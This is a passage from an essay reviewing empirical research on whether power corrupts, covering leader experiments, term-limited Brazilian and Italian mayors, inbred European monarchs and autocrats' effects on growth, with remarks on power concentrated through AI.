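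This is weaker support than it looks. The test of whether testosterone changed the effect on entitlement fell short of the usual threshold (p = 0.09), and the test for misuse of power only just passed it (p = 0.04). Misuse was also self-reported. Mead and colleagues compared each person's testosterone with that of others of the same sex, so a woman with high testosterone for a woman counted as high. Bendahan and colleagues reject that method because it treats her as equivalent to a man with several times as much of the hormone, so the two teams were not quite testing the same thing.

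### Power or a bigger temptation

Bendahan and colleagues offer a simple model of what happens inside a leader. Suppose *x* measures how much the leader takes, and *n* is the most that other people would accept as fair. For any *x* above *n*, the leader's satisfaction is

satisfaction = *L* + *l* × *x* − *c*(*p*) × (*x* − *n*)

*L* is the money the leader starts with, and *l* is the gain from taking one more unit. The last term is the discomfort of breaking the norm, where *c*(*p*) is the discomfort per unit for a leader with power *p*. Leaders go beyond the norm whenever *l* is greater than *c*(*p*). The crucial assumption is that *c* falls as power rises. If one more unit is worth $1 and the discomfort of taking it is equivalent to losing $1.20, the leader stops at the norm. If power reduces that discomfort to the equivalent of 80 cents, the leader takes as much as possible.

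On this account, power changes people by dulling their discomfort. But the experiments cannot show that the discomfort fell, because both ways of adding power also changed the decision. With one follower, the selfish option takes 60 points from that person. With three, it takes only 20 from each. A leader who will never take more than 30 points from any one person would refuse the selfish option with one follower and accept it with three, with the same scruples in both cases.

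Bendahan and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the design. They argue that if each follower had lost 60 points regardless of group size, leaders with more followers would also have had to gain more money, and the experiment could not have separated the effect of followers from the effect of the prize. They add that public corruption works in the same way, since a politician who steals from the treasury takes very little from each taxpayer. That makes the finding more relevant to government, but it attributes the leader's behavior to how little each person loses when there are many followers, rather than to the leader's character.

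The fourth option has a different flaw. In the first study it offered the leader 150 extra points, worth $8.40, while the ordinary selfish option offered 50 points, worth $2.80. The model assumes that discomfort grows in proportion to the amount taken, so a larger gain is no more tempting than a smaller one unless power has weakened the leader's conscience. But real people may feel a fixed amount of guilt for breaking the norm, however much they take. Someone who feels about $5 worth of guilt would turn down $2.80 and accept $8.40. Adding the fourth option would lead that person to act selfishly without weakening their conscience.

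The timing in the second study suggests that temptation made leaders more selfish. Their selfishness increased modestly when they gained two followers, and chance alone would produce an increase that large about 6% of the time. It rose much more clearly in the third stage, when the very selfish option became available. Leaders whose position never changed did not become more selfish over the 15 rounds. If simply exercising control wore down people's standards, these leaders should have become at least a little more selfish.

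Giurge and colleagues repeated the first study's design at a European university and analysed the choices of 149 leaders. They kept the same options and paid €5 per hundred points. The figures for Bendahan and colleagues are predicted probabilities of a selfish or very selfish choice, while those for Giurge and colleagues are proportions calculated from their raw counts.

| Leader's position | Bendahan and colleagues | Giurge and colleagues |
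|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 39% | 24% |
| Three followers, three options | 61% | 26% |
| One follower, four options | 59% | 53% |
| Three followers, four options | 78% | 47% |

Having more options made leaders more selfish in both studies, but having more followers did so only in the first. In the second study, 25% of leaders with three options chose selfishly, compared with 51% of those with four. Among those with four, 29% chose the ordinary selfish option and 22% chose the added, very selfish one, which accounts for most of the increase. This fits the idea that the larger payoff led more people to act selfishly, although some may also have moved to the ordinary selfish option because it looked moderate next to the very selfish one.

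Having more followers did lower leaders' scores on a standard test of moral reasoning, which they took after learning their role but before dividing the money. The test asked them to pick the considerations that mattered most in three dilemmas, such as whether a doctor should give an overdose of painkillers to a patient in pain. The score is the share of weight a person gives to principles of justice and the common good, as opposed to self-interest, approval or existing rules. Leaders with three followers scored six or seven points lower than leaders with one, in a sample that averaged 39. The number of followers has no bearing on what the doctor should do, so this looks more like a change in the person than any of the payout results do.

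But the lower scores did not lead to more selfish payouts overall. Giurge and colleagues call their evidence for an indirect link only suggestive, and it depends on how they set up the analysis. Leaders with three followers also tended to be in larger sessions, which might have affected them in some other way. The effect of extra options was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included 14 leaders they had left out because their sessions were too small to guarantee anonymity. They suggest that leaders who could work out who their followers were may have held back, in which case the effect depends partly on anonymity.

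Both studies still support the finding that people with wider discretion took more for themselves. This matters even if nobody's values changed. A decisive advantage in AI would mainly give a company or government new options, since it could do many things that now require other people's consent, and some of them would bring enormous rewards. People who refused every small abuse might still commit a very large one. A rule that removed the worst options would help in that case, whether or not power changes people's character.

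Neither study can show whether power made leaders more selfish or revealed selfishness they already had, because the researchers never took the power back. A final stage that returned leaders to one follower and three options would have shown whether their extra selfishness lasted after they lost power.

### People who behave better with power

Power can make some people more selfish and others less, which an average would hide. *Does power corrupt or enable?* (DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment on moral identity, meaning how central being a moral person is to someone's sense of self. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly, as Acton would expect, while people with a strong one acted less selfishly. DeCelles and colleagues traced the difference to moral awareness, which is noticing that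 a decision has a moral side. Feeling powerful sharpened that awareness in people with a strong moral identity and dulled it in the others.

Serena Chen, Annette Lee-Chai and John Bargh had reported something similar in 2001. They chose students who tended to see relationships either as exchanges, in which each side keeps track of what it is owed, or as communal, in which people respond to each other's needs. The students then divided a set of tasks between themselves and an absent person. According to MacLellan's summary, those with an exchange outlook gave more of the work to the absent person, while those with a communal outlook took on more of it themselves.

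On the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Grigorios Lamprinakos describes two experiments published in 2024. Participants listed either positive or negative thoughts about cheating, then recalled a time when they had high or low power. In the first experiment, students said whether they intended to cheat on their partner. In the second, online workers earned 70 cents and could gain up to $4 more by exaggerating how many problems they had solved. Power increased cheating among people who had listed positive thoughts about it and reduced it among those who had listed negative ones. Lamprinakos and his co-authors think power makes people trust whatever they are already thinking.

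All three results fit the disclosure hypothesis because they suggest that power brings out traits people already have. They would also give some support to Caro's view that power can show a leader's good side. If the results held for rulers, choosing the right person would matter a great deal, and a sufficiently principled ruler might improve in office.

There are good reasons for caution. Lamprinakos used the recall task, with its known weaknesses, and the experimenters had asked for the thoughts about cheating only minutes earlier, so these were not settled convictions. Feeling powerful is also different from having power. People in a survey can feel powerful without having much power, perhaps because they behave well at work and earn respect for it. Bendahan and colleagues gave people actual control over money, and honesty did not prevent the decline. Honesty and moral identity are different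 traits, so the findings do not directly contradict each other, but the less encouraging result comes from the study with real power and real temptation.

Some experiments suggest that how people understand their position also matters. Giurge and colleagues cite work in which leaders who saw power as a responsibility did less harm than those who saw it as an opportunity, though they note that such studies may also have signalled to participants what the experimenters wanted. In an experiment by Jennifer Overbeck and Bernadette Park, people playing professors remembered more about an email exchange than people playing students did. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that powerful people stop noticing others. But a professor's job includes keeping track of students, so the role may have come with expectations about how to behave, as the role of guard did in the Stanford experiment.

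Giurge and colleagues cite a study by Michel Handgraaf and colleagues, which found that people with more power over a bargaining partner kept more for themselves, but that this effect weakened when the partner was completely powerless. Total dependence may make people feel responsible in a way that partial dependence does not. This result is a weak basis for broader conclusions, though, because the leaders in the studies by Bendahan and Giurge had completely powerless followers, and a large share of them still took the money.

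### Small sums and short sessions

Nearly all of this evidence comes from students, often business students. MacLellan cites a 1973 study in which business students scored higher than working managers on a test of Machiavellianism, and an experiment in which nurses were much more willing than business and economics students to put money into a common pot. The participants in these studies may therefore have been unusually selfish. Random assignment still makes the comparison between more and less powerful leaders fair, but nurses might have responded differently to the same increase in power.

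The stakes in these experiments were small. Leaders in Bendahan's first study earned between about $12 and $21 for roughly 15 minutes, and those in the second averaged $59. Someone might take an extra $8 from a classmate as a game and still refuse to ruin a stranger. But rulers face temptations far larger than $8, and the experiments suggest that more people give in as the temptation grows. It is hard to know whether the small harm or the small temptation matters more, because no ethics committee would let an experimenter offer volunteers the chance to do serious harm.

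The leaders were also anonymous, so nobody could blame them, and they knew the session would soon end. Most real leaders have reputations to protect, which should make them behave better than the students did. A ruler with a decisive advantage might have little need of a good reputation, and so be more like the anonymous students than an ordinary politician is. But a ruler also has enemies, flatterers and a position to defend, and the students had none of these. No student could use a selfish choice to gain more followers later or to stop the experimenter from ending the session.

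The biggest limitation of these experiments is that they are short. Bendahan and colleagues ran 15 rounds partly because they suspected that corruption might grow by small steps. They saw leaders respond to new options, but saw no drift among leaders whose position stayed the same. A slow change in character could easily fail to appear in one session of 15 quick decisions, so the experiment cannot show whether the same person would take more in the tenth year of power than in the first.

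## What officeholders do when checks are weakened

Elected officials hold real power for years and can gain far more by abusing it than the few dollars at stake in laboratory experiments. Some also lose a check while in office, such as when a term limit bars them from running again. But offices aren't assigned at random, so differences between winners and losers may have existed before the election. Very close elections help researchers get around this problem because chance largely decides who wins.

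### Why a close election works like a lottery

If a candidate wins a seat by 11 votes out of 6,000, rain on polling day or a story in that morning's paper could have reversed the result. The winners and losers of such close races are probably much alike, whereas those separated by 2,000 votes may differ in many ways.

Economists and political scientists use this in a method called regression discontinuity. In its simplest form, they estimate

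outcome = *a* + *β* × *I* + *f*(*W*) + error

*W* is the candidate's margin over the nearest rival, negative for losers. *I* is 1 for winners and 0 for losers. The smooth curve *f*(*W*) accounts for gradual differences between weak and strong candidates, and *β* is the jump in the outcome where the margin crosses zero. Since nothing else about the candidates should jump at that point, researchers attribute *β* to winning.

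The method has weaknesses. Very close races are rare, so researchers either work with few cases or include less close ones and rely on having drawn the curve correctly. Some candidates may be able to tip a tight race through fraud or last-minute spending, and then the narrow winners would not be a random group. Researchers check for this by looking for a suspicious surplus of narrow winners. The results also describe only politicians in tight races, who have the most to fear from voters, so a mayor who wins by 40 points might behave quite differently.

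Researchers can use close elections to compare candidates or towns. If they compare candidates, chance decided which ones took office. If they compare towns where the sitting mayor barely won or barely lost, chance decided which towns kept an experienced mayor and which got a new one. Those towns should be alike, but their mayors may differ in more than experience.

### Reciprocity among Zambian politicians

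The cleanest evidence about individuals comes from Zambia. In *Effect of holding office on the behavior of politicians*, Enemark, Gibson and colleagues (2016) studied politicians who had narrowly won or lost an earlier election, and found that holding office made politicians more reciprocal, meaning more inclined to return favours. They measured reciprocity with games. In a standard game of this type, one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Sending money back only reduces the second player's earnings, so the amount returned shows how strongly that person feels bound to repay others.

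This study comes closer than the other studies of politicians to showing a change in the person. A game has no voters to please and no contracts to award, so the ordinary incentives of office should matter much less. They may not disappear, because a sitting politician has more reason than a defeated one to look generous in front of researchers. Losing may also have its own effect, since someone who spent their savings on a campaign and narrowly lost might be less inclined to repay anybody, just as remembering a bad boss might explain some of the laboratory findings about power.

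Even if office did change these politicians, it did not obviously make them worse. Enemark and colleagues point out that reciprocity underlies vote trading between legislators and help for constituents, as well as the corrupt exchange of public money for private wealth. A councillor with a strong sense of obligation may work to get a well for the village that supported her, and may also steer the digging contract to the man who paid for her campaign posters.

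Armand, Coutts and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring corruption in the field using behavioral games*, had local leaders in Mozambique play a game in which they could receive bribes. Those whom the researchers had seen taking community money tended to return the favour when bribed. In a laboratory experiment by Dalmia, Drazen and Ozbay, wanting re-election limited how much leaders rewarded the people who had voted for them, but did not stop them from doing so.

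Reciprocity helps people who can do a powerful person favours. In a democracy that includes many people, though contractors and donors usually have more to offer than the average voter. If AI did the work of soldiers, officials and employees, almost nobody would have anything to offer, so even a ruler who returned every favour would owe most people nothing.

### Brazilian mayors who could not run again

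*Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2010) measures dishonesty more directly, using audit reports from Brazil. The audits were part of a federal programme that began in 2003 and chose towns by public lottery. Ten to fifteen auditors spent about a week in each town, checking the accounts and inspecting public works. They examined spending from 2001 onwards, much of which took place before any mayor could have known about the programme.

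Ferraz and Finan counted money as stolen when auditors found rigged contracts, inflated invoices or funds that had disappeared. In the town of Itapetinga, officials advertised contracts for school lunches one hour before the deadline, and the only firm that bid belonged to the mayor's brother. Of the 496 towns with audit reports, 79% had at least one case of corruption.

Mayors in Brazil may serve only two terms in a row, so second-term mayors cannot run for immediate re-election. They misused about 7.4% of the audited money. The share was 1.9 percentage points lower under first-term mayors, which Ferraz and Finan describe as 27% less. With controls for the town and the mayor, the gap was 2.7 points, or about $55,000 for a town that received the average $2 million in federal transfers.

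The lottery chose which towns to audit, but voters decided which towns had a second-term mayor. A politician who has won twice may be more skilful and have had more practice at stealing, so Ferraz and Finan tried several narrower comparisons. The standard error in the table measures the uncertainty of each estimate, and a gap of less than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

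| Second-term mayors compared with | How much more they stole (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All first-term mayors, with controls | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| First-term mayors who went on to win re-election | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| First-term mayors who had been mayor some years earlier | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| First-term mayors with any earlier experience as mayor or local legislator | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| New mayors, in an analysis based on close races | 2.8 to 4.7 | 1.9 to 2.9 |

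The estimates all point the same way, which is reassuring, but the evidence from close races is less conclusive than it may seem. Only 328 incumbents had run for re-election, and the size of the gap depended on which curve Ferraz and Finan fitted to the data. The smallest estimates could well be due to chance.

The comparison with former mayors is the most useful for judging whether power changes people. These politicians had already run a town in the late 1980s or the 1990s. If four years in power had done lasting damage to their honesty, they should have stolen about as much as second-term mayors, but they stole much less while they still had an election to win. They may have recovered during their years out of office, or the damage may take longer than four years.

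### How a dishonest mayor decides

Ferraz and Finan explain the pattern with a model in which nobody's character changes. Some politicians are honest and always serve the voters. The others are corrupt, and in each term they get one chance to take an amount *r*, which varies from term to term. If they take it in the first term, voters notice that something has gone wrong and replace them. If they refrain, voters can't tell them from honest politicians and re-elect them. A corrupt first-term mayor therefore behaves well whenever

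*r* ≤ *δ* × (*µ* + *E*)

Here *µ* is the average amount there will be to steal next term, *E* is what the mayor would pay for the status of office, and *δ* is a number below 1 that discounts the future. Suppose, for example, that *µ* is $90,000, *E* is $60,000 and *δ* is 0.8. The right-hand side is then $120,000, so the mayor turns down a chance to steal $100,000. In the last term, the mayor has no next term to lose and would steal even $100.

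This is the disclosure hypothesis in mathematical form, and it implies that a leader's good behaviour can be weak evidence of good intentions. Suppose half of all mayors are corrupt, and 80% of the corrupt ones find it worthwhile to behave in their first term. Out of 100 new mayors, 50 behave well because they are honest and 40 because they want another term. Seeing a mayor behave well therefore raises the chance that the mayor is honest only from 50% to about 56%. Good conduct by the head of an AI company who still depends on investors, staff and regulators may be equally weak evidence.

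Several other findings fit the model. First-term mayors brought in more federal grants for visible projects such as roads and clinics, and their lead grew as the election approached. But they did not differ detectably in lapses that voters rarely notice, such as badly stored medicine. Ferraz and Finan argue that this counts against the idea that mayors simply learn to be corrupt, because experience should then have increased these lapses as well as corruption. I'm not sure that follows, because storing medicine badly brings no profit, so a mayor who had learned to steal would have no reason to do more of it.

 

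Voters punish theft when they hear about it. Ferraz and Finan (2006), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, compared towns audited before an election with towns audited afterwards. Publishing the audits cut the sitting mayor's chance of re-election by about 20%, and by more in towns with a radio station.

### Italian mayors who stayed longer

Second-term mayors in Brazil cannot run in the next election, but they also have four more years of experience in the job than first-term mayors, so either could explain a difference between the two groups. In *Tenure in Office and Public Procurement*, Coviello and Gagliarducci tried to separate these effects using 28,058 Italian public works auctions held between 2000 and 2005. Firms in these auctions bid a discount off a ceiling price set by the town's engineers, so a smaller discount means a more expensive project.

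In Italian towns where the mayor had narrowly won another term, auctions for public contracts drew 11.5% fewer bidders and the winning discount was 5.7% smaller than in towns where a newcomer had narrowly won. The largest share of contracts going to any single firm was about a quarter higher. The extra cost was modest, around €3,400 on an average project of €540,000. Under Italy's unusual rules, the biggest discount does not always win, so fewer bidders need not mean weaker competition. But auctions with more bidders did tend to produce bigger discounts.

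Coviello and Gagliarducci also studied a March 1993 reform that limited Italian mayors to two terms. Terms that had begun before the reform did not count, so mayors first elected just before it could serve one term more than those first elected just after it. Each additional term reduced the number of bidders for public contracts by 16.7% and the winning bidder's discount by 9.9%.

The comparison around the reform separates time in office from being barred from re-election better than the close races do. Among the mayors in close races who had served more than one term, only 24 of 1,737 could run again, so long service and a binding term limit are hard to tell apart. The reform comparison consists mostly of second-term and third-term mayors, and about 91% of them faced the limit. But it has a different problem because the reform also changed how Italians elected their mayors, and the mayors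 elected afterwards were somewhat younger and better educated.

Longer-serving mayors' projects ran about a month later for each extra term, and these mayors also paid more for standard goods and services, whose quality varies less. Both findings suggest that the higher prices did not buy better work. Coviello and Gagliarducci think the most likely explanation is collusion, though they acknowledge that they have no direct evidence of wrongdoing. A mayor needs time to find contractors willing to make a deal, and their model, like the Brazilian one, assumes that each mayor either was or was not willing to collude from the start.

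A gradual loss of scruples would produce the same figures, however. Moving a long-serving mayor to a town full of strangers would help distinguish the two explanations, since the mayor would lose the contacts but keep any change in character, but nobody has run that experiment. Selection may also play a part. Coviello and Gagliarducci note that cautious voters may prefer a mediocre mayor they know to a challenger they don't, in which case incumbents in close races would already be worse at procurement than their rivals.

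The Brazilian study gives the strongest evidence on the effect of losing an incentive, and the study of the Italian reform on the effect of extra time in office. Only the Zambian study used games to measure politicians' behavior outside their jobs, and the trait it measured can do good or harm. None of these studies shows that holding office made anyone less honest.

### Whether office makes politicians rich

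Holding office in Sweden mostly doesn't make people richer, though one might expect it to if officials commonly used their power for themselves. In *On the Returns to Holding Political Office*, Berg (2020) compared local candidates who barely won a seat between 1991 and 2006 with candidates of the same party who barely missed one, and found no financial gain in either the short or the long run. In *Politicians' Payments in a Proportional Party System*, Berg (2020) found that members of the national parliament did gain, but mostly because the job pays well. The parliamentary result comes from comparing how the incomes of elected and unelected candidates changed over time, which works only if the two groups' incomes would otherwise have followed similar paths.

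The pattern was different in Britain, where serving in the House of Commons almost doubled the wealth of Conservative MPs who entered it between 1950 and 1970, while Labour MPs gained nothing measurable. The Conservatives' gains came largely from outside jobs, which the rules of the time allowed. Income records and estates can miss bribes and money hidden abroad, so these figures are a lower limit on what politicians took. Still, the contrast suggests that officeholders' gains depend a good deal on what their country permits and what others offer them.

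### The checks that remained

All these officials still answered to somebody. Brazilian mayors who could not seek a third consecutive term still faced federal auditors and prosecutors, and needed a local legislature to pass their budgets. Some hoped to return, and 12% of those in their second term from 2001 to 2004 won office again in 2008. In Italy, 46% of the mayors who had reached their term limit later won another post in the same local government, often as councillors, and 6% won higher office.

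Surprisingly, Italian mayors who could not run again got slightly better procurement results than those who could, with about 10% more bidders. Hope of higher office may explain this, since the opposite was true in small towns, where a mayor has less chance of moving up. Members of the US Congress also generally keep voting the same way after announcing their retirement. But voters may already have removed members they disagreed with, and many members probably decide to leave long before they announce it.

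Because these checks remained, the studies probably understate what would happen if every check disappeared. Brazil offers some direct evidence. In towns with local media or a public prosecutor, Ferraz and Finan found little difference in the stolen share between mayors who could run again and mayors who couldn't. In towns without local media, losing the prospect of re-election raised that share by 9 percentage points, more than three times the average effect. One check can apparently substitute for another, so removing one may do little visible harm until another is removed too. Towns without local media may also differ in other ways, such as being poorer, which could explain some of the gap.

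A ruler who expected to stay for good would be in less of a hurry to steal than a mayor in a final term, whose chance to steal ends with the term. But Coviello and Gagliarducci cite a study of Mexican firms in which unofficial payments to officials were higher when politicians had either a short or a long time ahead of them than when they had a moderate time left. Politicians with little time left take what they can, while firms have more reason to invest in those with a long future.

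The leader of an AI project who gained a decisive advantage would escape the constraints of voters, prosecutors, the press and the need for another job at about the same time. No mayor in these studies escaped more than one or two of these constraints, so evidence about anything closer to that leader's position has to come from rulers who never faced an election.

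## Absolute monarchs and benevolent dictators

Hereditary kings did not face elections, and most ruled until they died. Many modern dictators have ruled almost as long, either without elections or with elections they could not lose. Some of these rulers did a great deal for their countries, and people who favour strong leadership cite them as evidence that unchecked power can be safe with the right ruler. A benevolent dictator is an unchecked ruler who uses power mainly for the good of the ruled. A few rulers have come close to this, but it is much harder to say how common they are or whether anyone could have recognised them in advance.

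### Kings whom nobody chose

When a country prospers under a king whom historians call able, his ability may have caused the prosperity, or historians may call him able because the country prospered. Assigning kings to countries at random would settle the question. Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025) argue in *History's Masters* that Europe's royal families came close to doing this by accident.

Ottinger and Voigtländer studied 339 reigns in 13 states, including England, France, Prussia and Russia, from the tenth century to the eighteenth. An earlier version covered 331 monarchs and found somewhat smaller effects, according to a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research. They took their ratings of the rulers' ability from Frederick Adams Woods, a biology lecturer at MIT who graded European royals in the early twentieth century using biographies and reference works. Woods judged 123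 of the 339 clearly capable, 128 clearly incapable and 88 neither.

He also graded how each state fared during the reign, looking at its finances, armed forces, trade, law and order, general living conditions and other factors. He thought 143 reigns clearly good (about four in ten), 104 clearly bad (three in ten) and 92 neither. This is a rough guide to how often royal rule turned out well, because Woods was grading the strength of the state as much as the happiness of its people, and some of these kings had parliaments that could obstruct them.

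Abler rulers tended to have more successful states. When a ruler was one standard deviation (the typical spread between rulers) more able, the state's grade was 0.62 standard deviations higher. This proves little by itself, because Woods gave both grades, and a historian who knows that a king lost a war may rate him as less able for that reason.

Ottinger and Voigtländer got around this problem by using two facts about royal families. Rulers inherited the throne, usually as the eldest living son, whatever their talents. Centuries of marriage between relatives also made some heirs less able than others, for reasons unrelated to how their countries were doing.

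Geneticists measure this with the coefficient of inbreeding, the percentage chance that both of a person's copies of a gene come from the same ancestor. It is 6.25 for a child of first cousins, 12.5 for a child of an uncle and niece, and 25 for a child of a brother and sister. The parents of Carlos II of Spain were uncle and niece, but so many of their ancestors had also married relatives that his coefficient was 25.36. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined during his reign. Carlos III, who became king in 1759, had a coefficient of 3.9. Spain recovered during his reign, and Woods considered him enlightened and efficient.

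The families did not know that inbreeding was harmful. Woods didn't know either, and believed that marriages between successful dynasties produced better rulers, so any bias in his grades should have hidden the damage.

The calculation has two steps and uses the 238 rulers for whom family trees and both grades survive. A rise of one standard deviation in inbreeding lowered a ruler's ability by 0.31 standard deviations and the state's grade by 0.25. If inbreeding harmed states only by making their rulers less able, dividing the second number by the first gives the effect of ability itself, which is about 0.8. Ottinger and Voigtländer did the same for two outcomes that do not depend on Woods's opinion:

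| Outcome during the reign | Effect of one standard deviation more inbreeding | Implied effect of one standard deviation more ability |
|---|---|---|
| Woods's grade for the state | 0.25 standard deviations lower | 0.8 standard deviations higher |
| Territory | 5% smaller | 16% larger |
| Urban population | 4% smaller | 14% larger |

These are large effects for a single reign. In six states with annual estimates of income, a ruler one standard deviation more able also raised growth in income per person by about 0.2 percentage points a year, roughly the average growth rate of the period.

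The weak point is the assumption that inbreeding affected states only through the ruler's ability. Kings might have married their cousins when their countries were already in trouble, and passed the trouble on to their sons. To check this, Ottinger and Voigtländer used only the inbreeding built up in earlier generations, which the parents could hardly have calculated, and ignored the parents' relationship to each other. The effects were about as large. Inbreeding might also have damaged a ruler's temperament, but in a rough breakdown, about three-quarters of its effect came through intellect and much less through traits such as emotional stability.

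### Why parliaments made the king matter less

Ottinger and Voigtländer then scored the limits on each ruler's power from 1 to 7, year by year. They counted a ruler as constrained if the average for the years just before the reign was above 4, meaning that parliaments or similar bodies imposed substantial limits. Where rulers were unconstrained, one standard deviation more ability meant about 14% more territory and 16% more people in cities. Where rulers were constrained, ability made no detectable difference. In England, able kings did much better than less able ones before 1600, but this relationship disappeared after Parliament gained strength in the seventeenth century.

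The comparison is less secure than the main result. Splitting the rulers into two groups makes the estimates less precise, and the evidence is firmer for territory than for cities. Parliaments also arose mostly in north-western Europe, and the places that had them may have differed in other ways that made the king matter less. But the constrained states do not seem to have done worse than the others. They gained about as much territory, and their urban populations, if anything, grew faster.

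None of this shows that power corrupted kings. Woods graded intellect and wrote, "Moral traits are, as far as possible, left out of consideration," so a king he rated as capable could still have been cruel. Gaining territory also doesn't mean that a king served the people he ruled, since those in the provinces he conquered might have preferred to be left alone. Capable rulers fought fewer foreign wars and improved law and order, but cities inside their existing borders grew no faster than under other kings.

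The study does support the claim that results differ more from one ruler to the next when nobody can overrule them. On its figures, an unconstrained king one standard deviation above average in intelligence and another one standard deviation below would end up nearly 30 percentage points apart in territory after a single reign. Under a strong parliament, the same two kings would do about equally well. Cruelty and greed probably follow the same pattern, though nobody has run the equivalent test for character.

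Wide variation among rulers was easier to tolerate when good and bad reigns averaged out. Europe had 339 reigns across 13 rival states, and a disastrous king eventually died and left the throne to an heir who might be better. A decisive advantage in AI might leave the world with only one ruler and no way to try again. Even if unchecked rulers did about as well as constrained ones on average, there would be a strong reason to prefer constraint.

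### What autocrats do for growth

Modern economists have better data than Woods had, mostly on economic growth. Growth is a poor measure of benevolence, but it is relevant because a ruler who leaves people destitute is hardly serving them, and because defenders of strongmen usually cite growth.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied national leaders who died in office between 1945 and 2000. Leaders often lose power because the economy is failing, so a difference in growth before and after an ordinary change of leader is weak evidence of a leader's effect. Deaths from causes such as heart attacks and plane crashes avoid this problem because they are unrelated to the economy. Jones and Olken excluded assassinations, which can be related to it, and found 57 deaths with enough data to compare growth in the five years before and after.

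Average growth did not change after these deaths, as one would expect if good leaders were as likely to die as bad ones. But growth in individual countries rose or fell by unusually large amounts. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% afterwards. In Mozambique, the economy shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in 1986.

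Jones and Olken turned the size of these swings into an estimate of how much a leader matters. In simplified form:

effect of one standard deviation of leader quality = *s* × √((*J* − 1) / *T*)

Here *s* is how much growth normally varies from year to year, about 6 percentage points in these countries, and *T* is the five-year window. *J* compares the swings in growth around leaders' deaths with the swings in ordinary years, so it would be about 1 if leaders made no difference. For all 57 deaths *J* was 1.31, which gives an effect of about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year. For autocrats alone it was 1.62, which gives 2.1 points, and the effects were strongest where there was neither a legislature nor a political party. There was no detectable effect for democratic leaders.

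An extra 2.1 percentage points of growth a year would make an economy about 50% larger after twenty years than under an average ruler. A ruler who lowered growth by the same amount would leave it about a third smaller. This matches the pattern among the kings, although the method, the centuries and most of the continents are different. However, the method measures only the differences between successive leaders, so Jones and Olken would have found the same thing whether autocrats ranged from average to excellent or from average to catastrophic.

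Some autocrats have presided over excellent growth. *Making Autocracy Work* (Besley and Kudamatsu, 2007) compared 313 regimes that lasted at least five years, counting a new regime whenever a country's rules for choosing and limiting its leaders changed. The fastest-growing fifth, about 63 regimes, included 35 autocracies, among them those in Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and China. But autocracies were also more common than democracies among the very worst performers.

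Besley and Kudamatsu tested whether the 35 regimes belonged on the list by comparing growth under each one with its country's usual growth. They also allowed for poor countries' ability to catch up quickly, and discounted short-lived regimes that merely rebuilt after a collapse. Only 21 passed every test that applied to them. Several East Asian autocracies did not, because their economies had grown quickly for decades whatever the regime.

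Besley and Kudamatsu's explanation for the successes involves a check on the leader. Every autocrat depends on a group of insiders, such as generals or senior party officials, who could remove him. They call this group the selectorate. The insiders will remove a bad leader only if they expect to keep their own positions afterwards. If his fall might bring their enemies to power, they put up with him however badly he governs. In Brazil in 1967, the armed forces replaced a president whose economic policies had disappointed many officers, and the generals stayed in charge. After Mao's death, China's Politburo, the small committee at the top of the Communist Party, eased out his chosen successor and later dismissed two more party leaders. Leaders changed more often in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones.

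Besley and Kudamatsu admit that the theory fits Franco's Spain and 1970s South Korea poorly. But if it is even partly right, many of the best-performing autocracies are bad examples of unchecked power, because a few dozen people could remove the leader.

Their list of successes also shows that growth is poor evidence of a ruler's goodness. They considered income, health and schooling, and the regimes that did well on at least two of the three included Romania from 1948 to 1977, partly under Nicolae Ceaușescu, and Chile from 1973 to 1981, when Augusto Pinochet's security forces were killing and torturing opponents.

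### Luck, credit and exaggeration

Even where growth was real, the ruler may not have caused it. Harvests, oil prices and wars in neighbouring countries shift growth by several points a year, so a leader who takes office at a good moment looks very capable. In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to estimate how much credit or blame individual leaders deserve for growth. Their earlier paper, *Shrinking dictators*, adapted a method that researchers use to judge schoolteachers by their pupils' results, which may be good just because the class is strong.

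A simple version shows the idea. Suppose leaders' true contributions to growth vary by *v* and each year's luck varies by *s*, both measured as standard deviations. The share of a leader's above-average growth that he probably caused is then

*v*² / (*v*² + *s*²/*n*)

where *n* is the number of years in office. With Jones and Olken's figures of 1.5 points for leaders and 6 points for luck, the share is 24% after five years, 38% after ten and 56% after twenty. If a country grows 4 points faster than usual for ten years, the best guess is that its leader added about 1.5 points. The formula is generous to the leader, because it treats each year's luck as separate, whereas a boom in the price of copper can last a decade.

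Easterly and Pennings concluded that few leaders made a contribution to growth distinguishable from chance, and that a country's average growth during a leader's tenure is a very poor guide to what the leader added. This does not contradict Jones and Olken, because leaders can matter a good deal in general even though the figures are too noisy to show which ones did.

Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, tested whether autocrats who appear to raise growth are more common than chance would produce. Among 1,000 rulers who had no effect on growth, about 25 would still appear to have raised it if the threshold were growth high enough to happen by chance one time in forty. Rizio and Skali used this sort of baseline to assess data from 133 countries between 1858 and 2010. Autocrats with unusually high growth were only about as common as chance predicted,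 while those with unusually low growth were significantly more common than chance predicted.

In the five or ten years after the apparently good rulers took power, growth was no different from before, so they seem to have inherited a boom. Growth fell under the bad ones.

This is probably the best evidence on how often dictators help, although it is not conclusive. Noisy data could hide autocrats who did moderate good, but it should also hide those who did moderate harm, and the harmful ones still showed up. A more serious problem is that a civil war or coup can both bring in a dictator and wreck the economy, in which case the dictator is not responsible for all the damage. Rizio and Skali also took "benevolent" to mean little more than maximising national income, so a ruler who spent money on clinics at the expense of faster growth would get no credit.

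Growth figures tend to favor autocrats, who can pressure the officials who compile them. In a 2022 paper in the *Journal of Political Economy*, the economist Luis Martínez compared official growth with satellite measurements of countries' brightness at night, which usually increases as economies grow. The same increase in light went with a larger increase in reported income in more authoritarian countries, and the gap was wider where governments had more reason to exaggerate or fewer people able to stop them. Martínez estimated that the most authoritarian governments overstated annual growth by as much as 35%. A government that reported 8% growth might have achieved about 6%, which would still be impressive but would move many countries down growth rankings.

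### Lee, Park, Kagame and Mugabe

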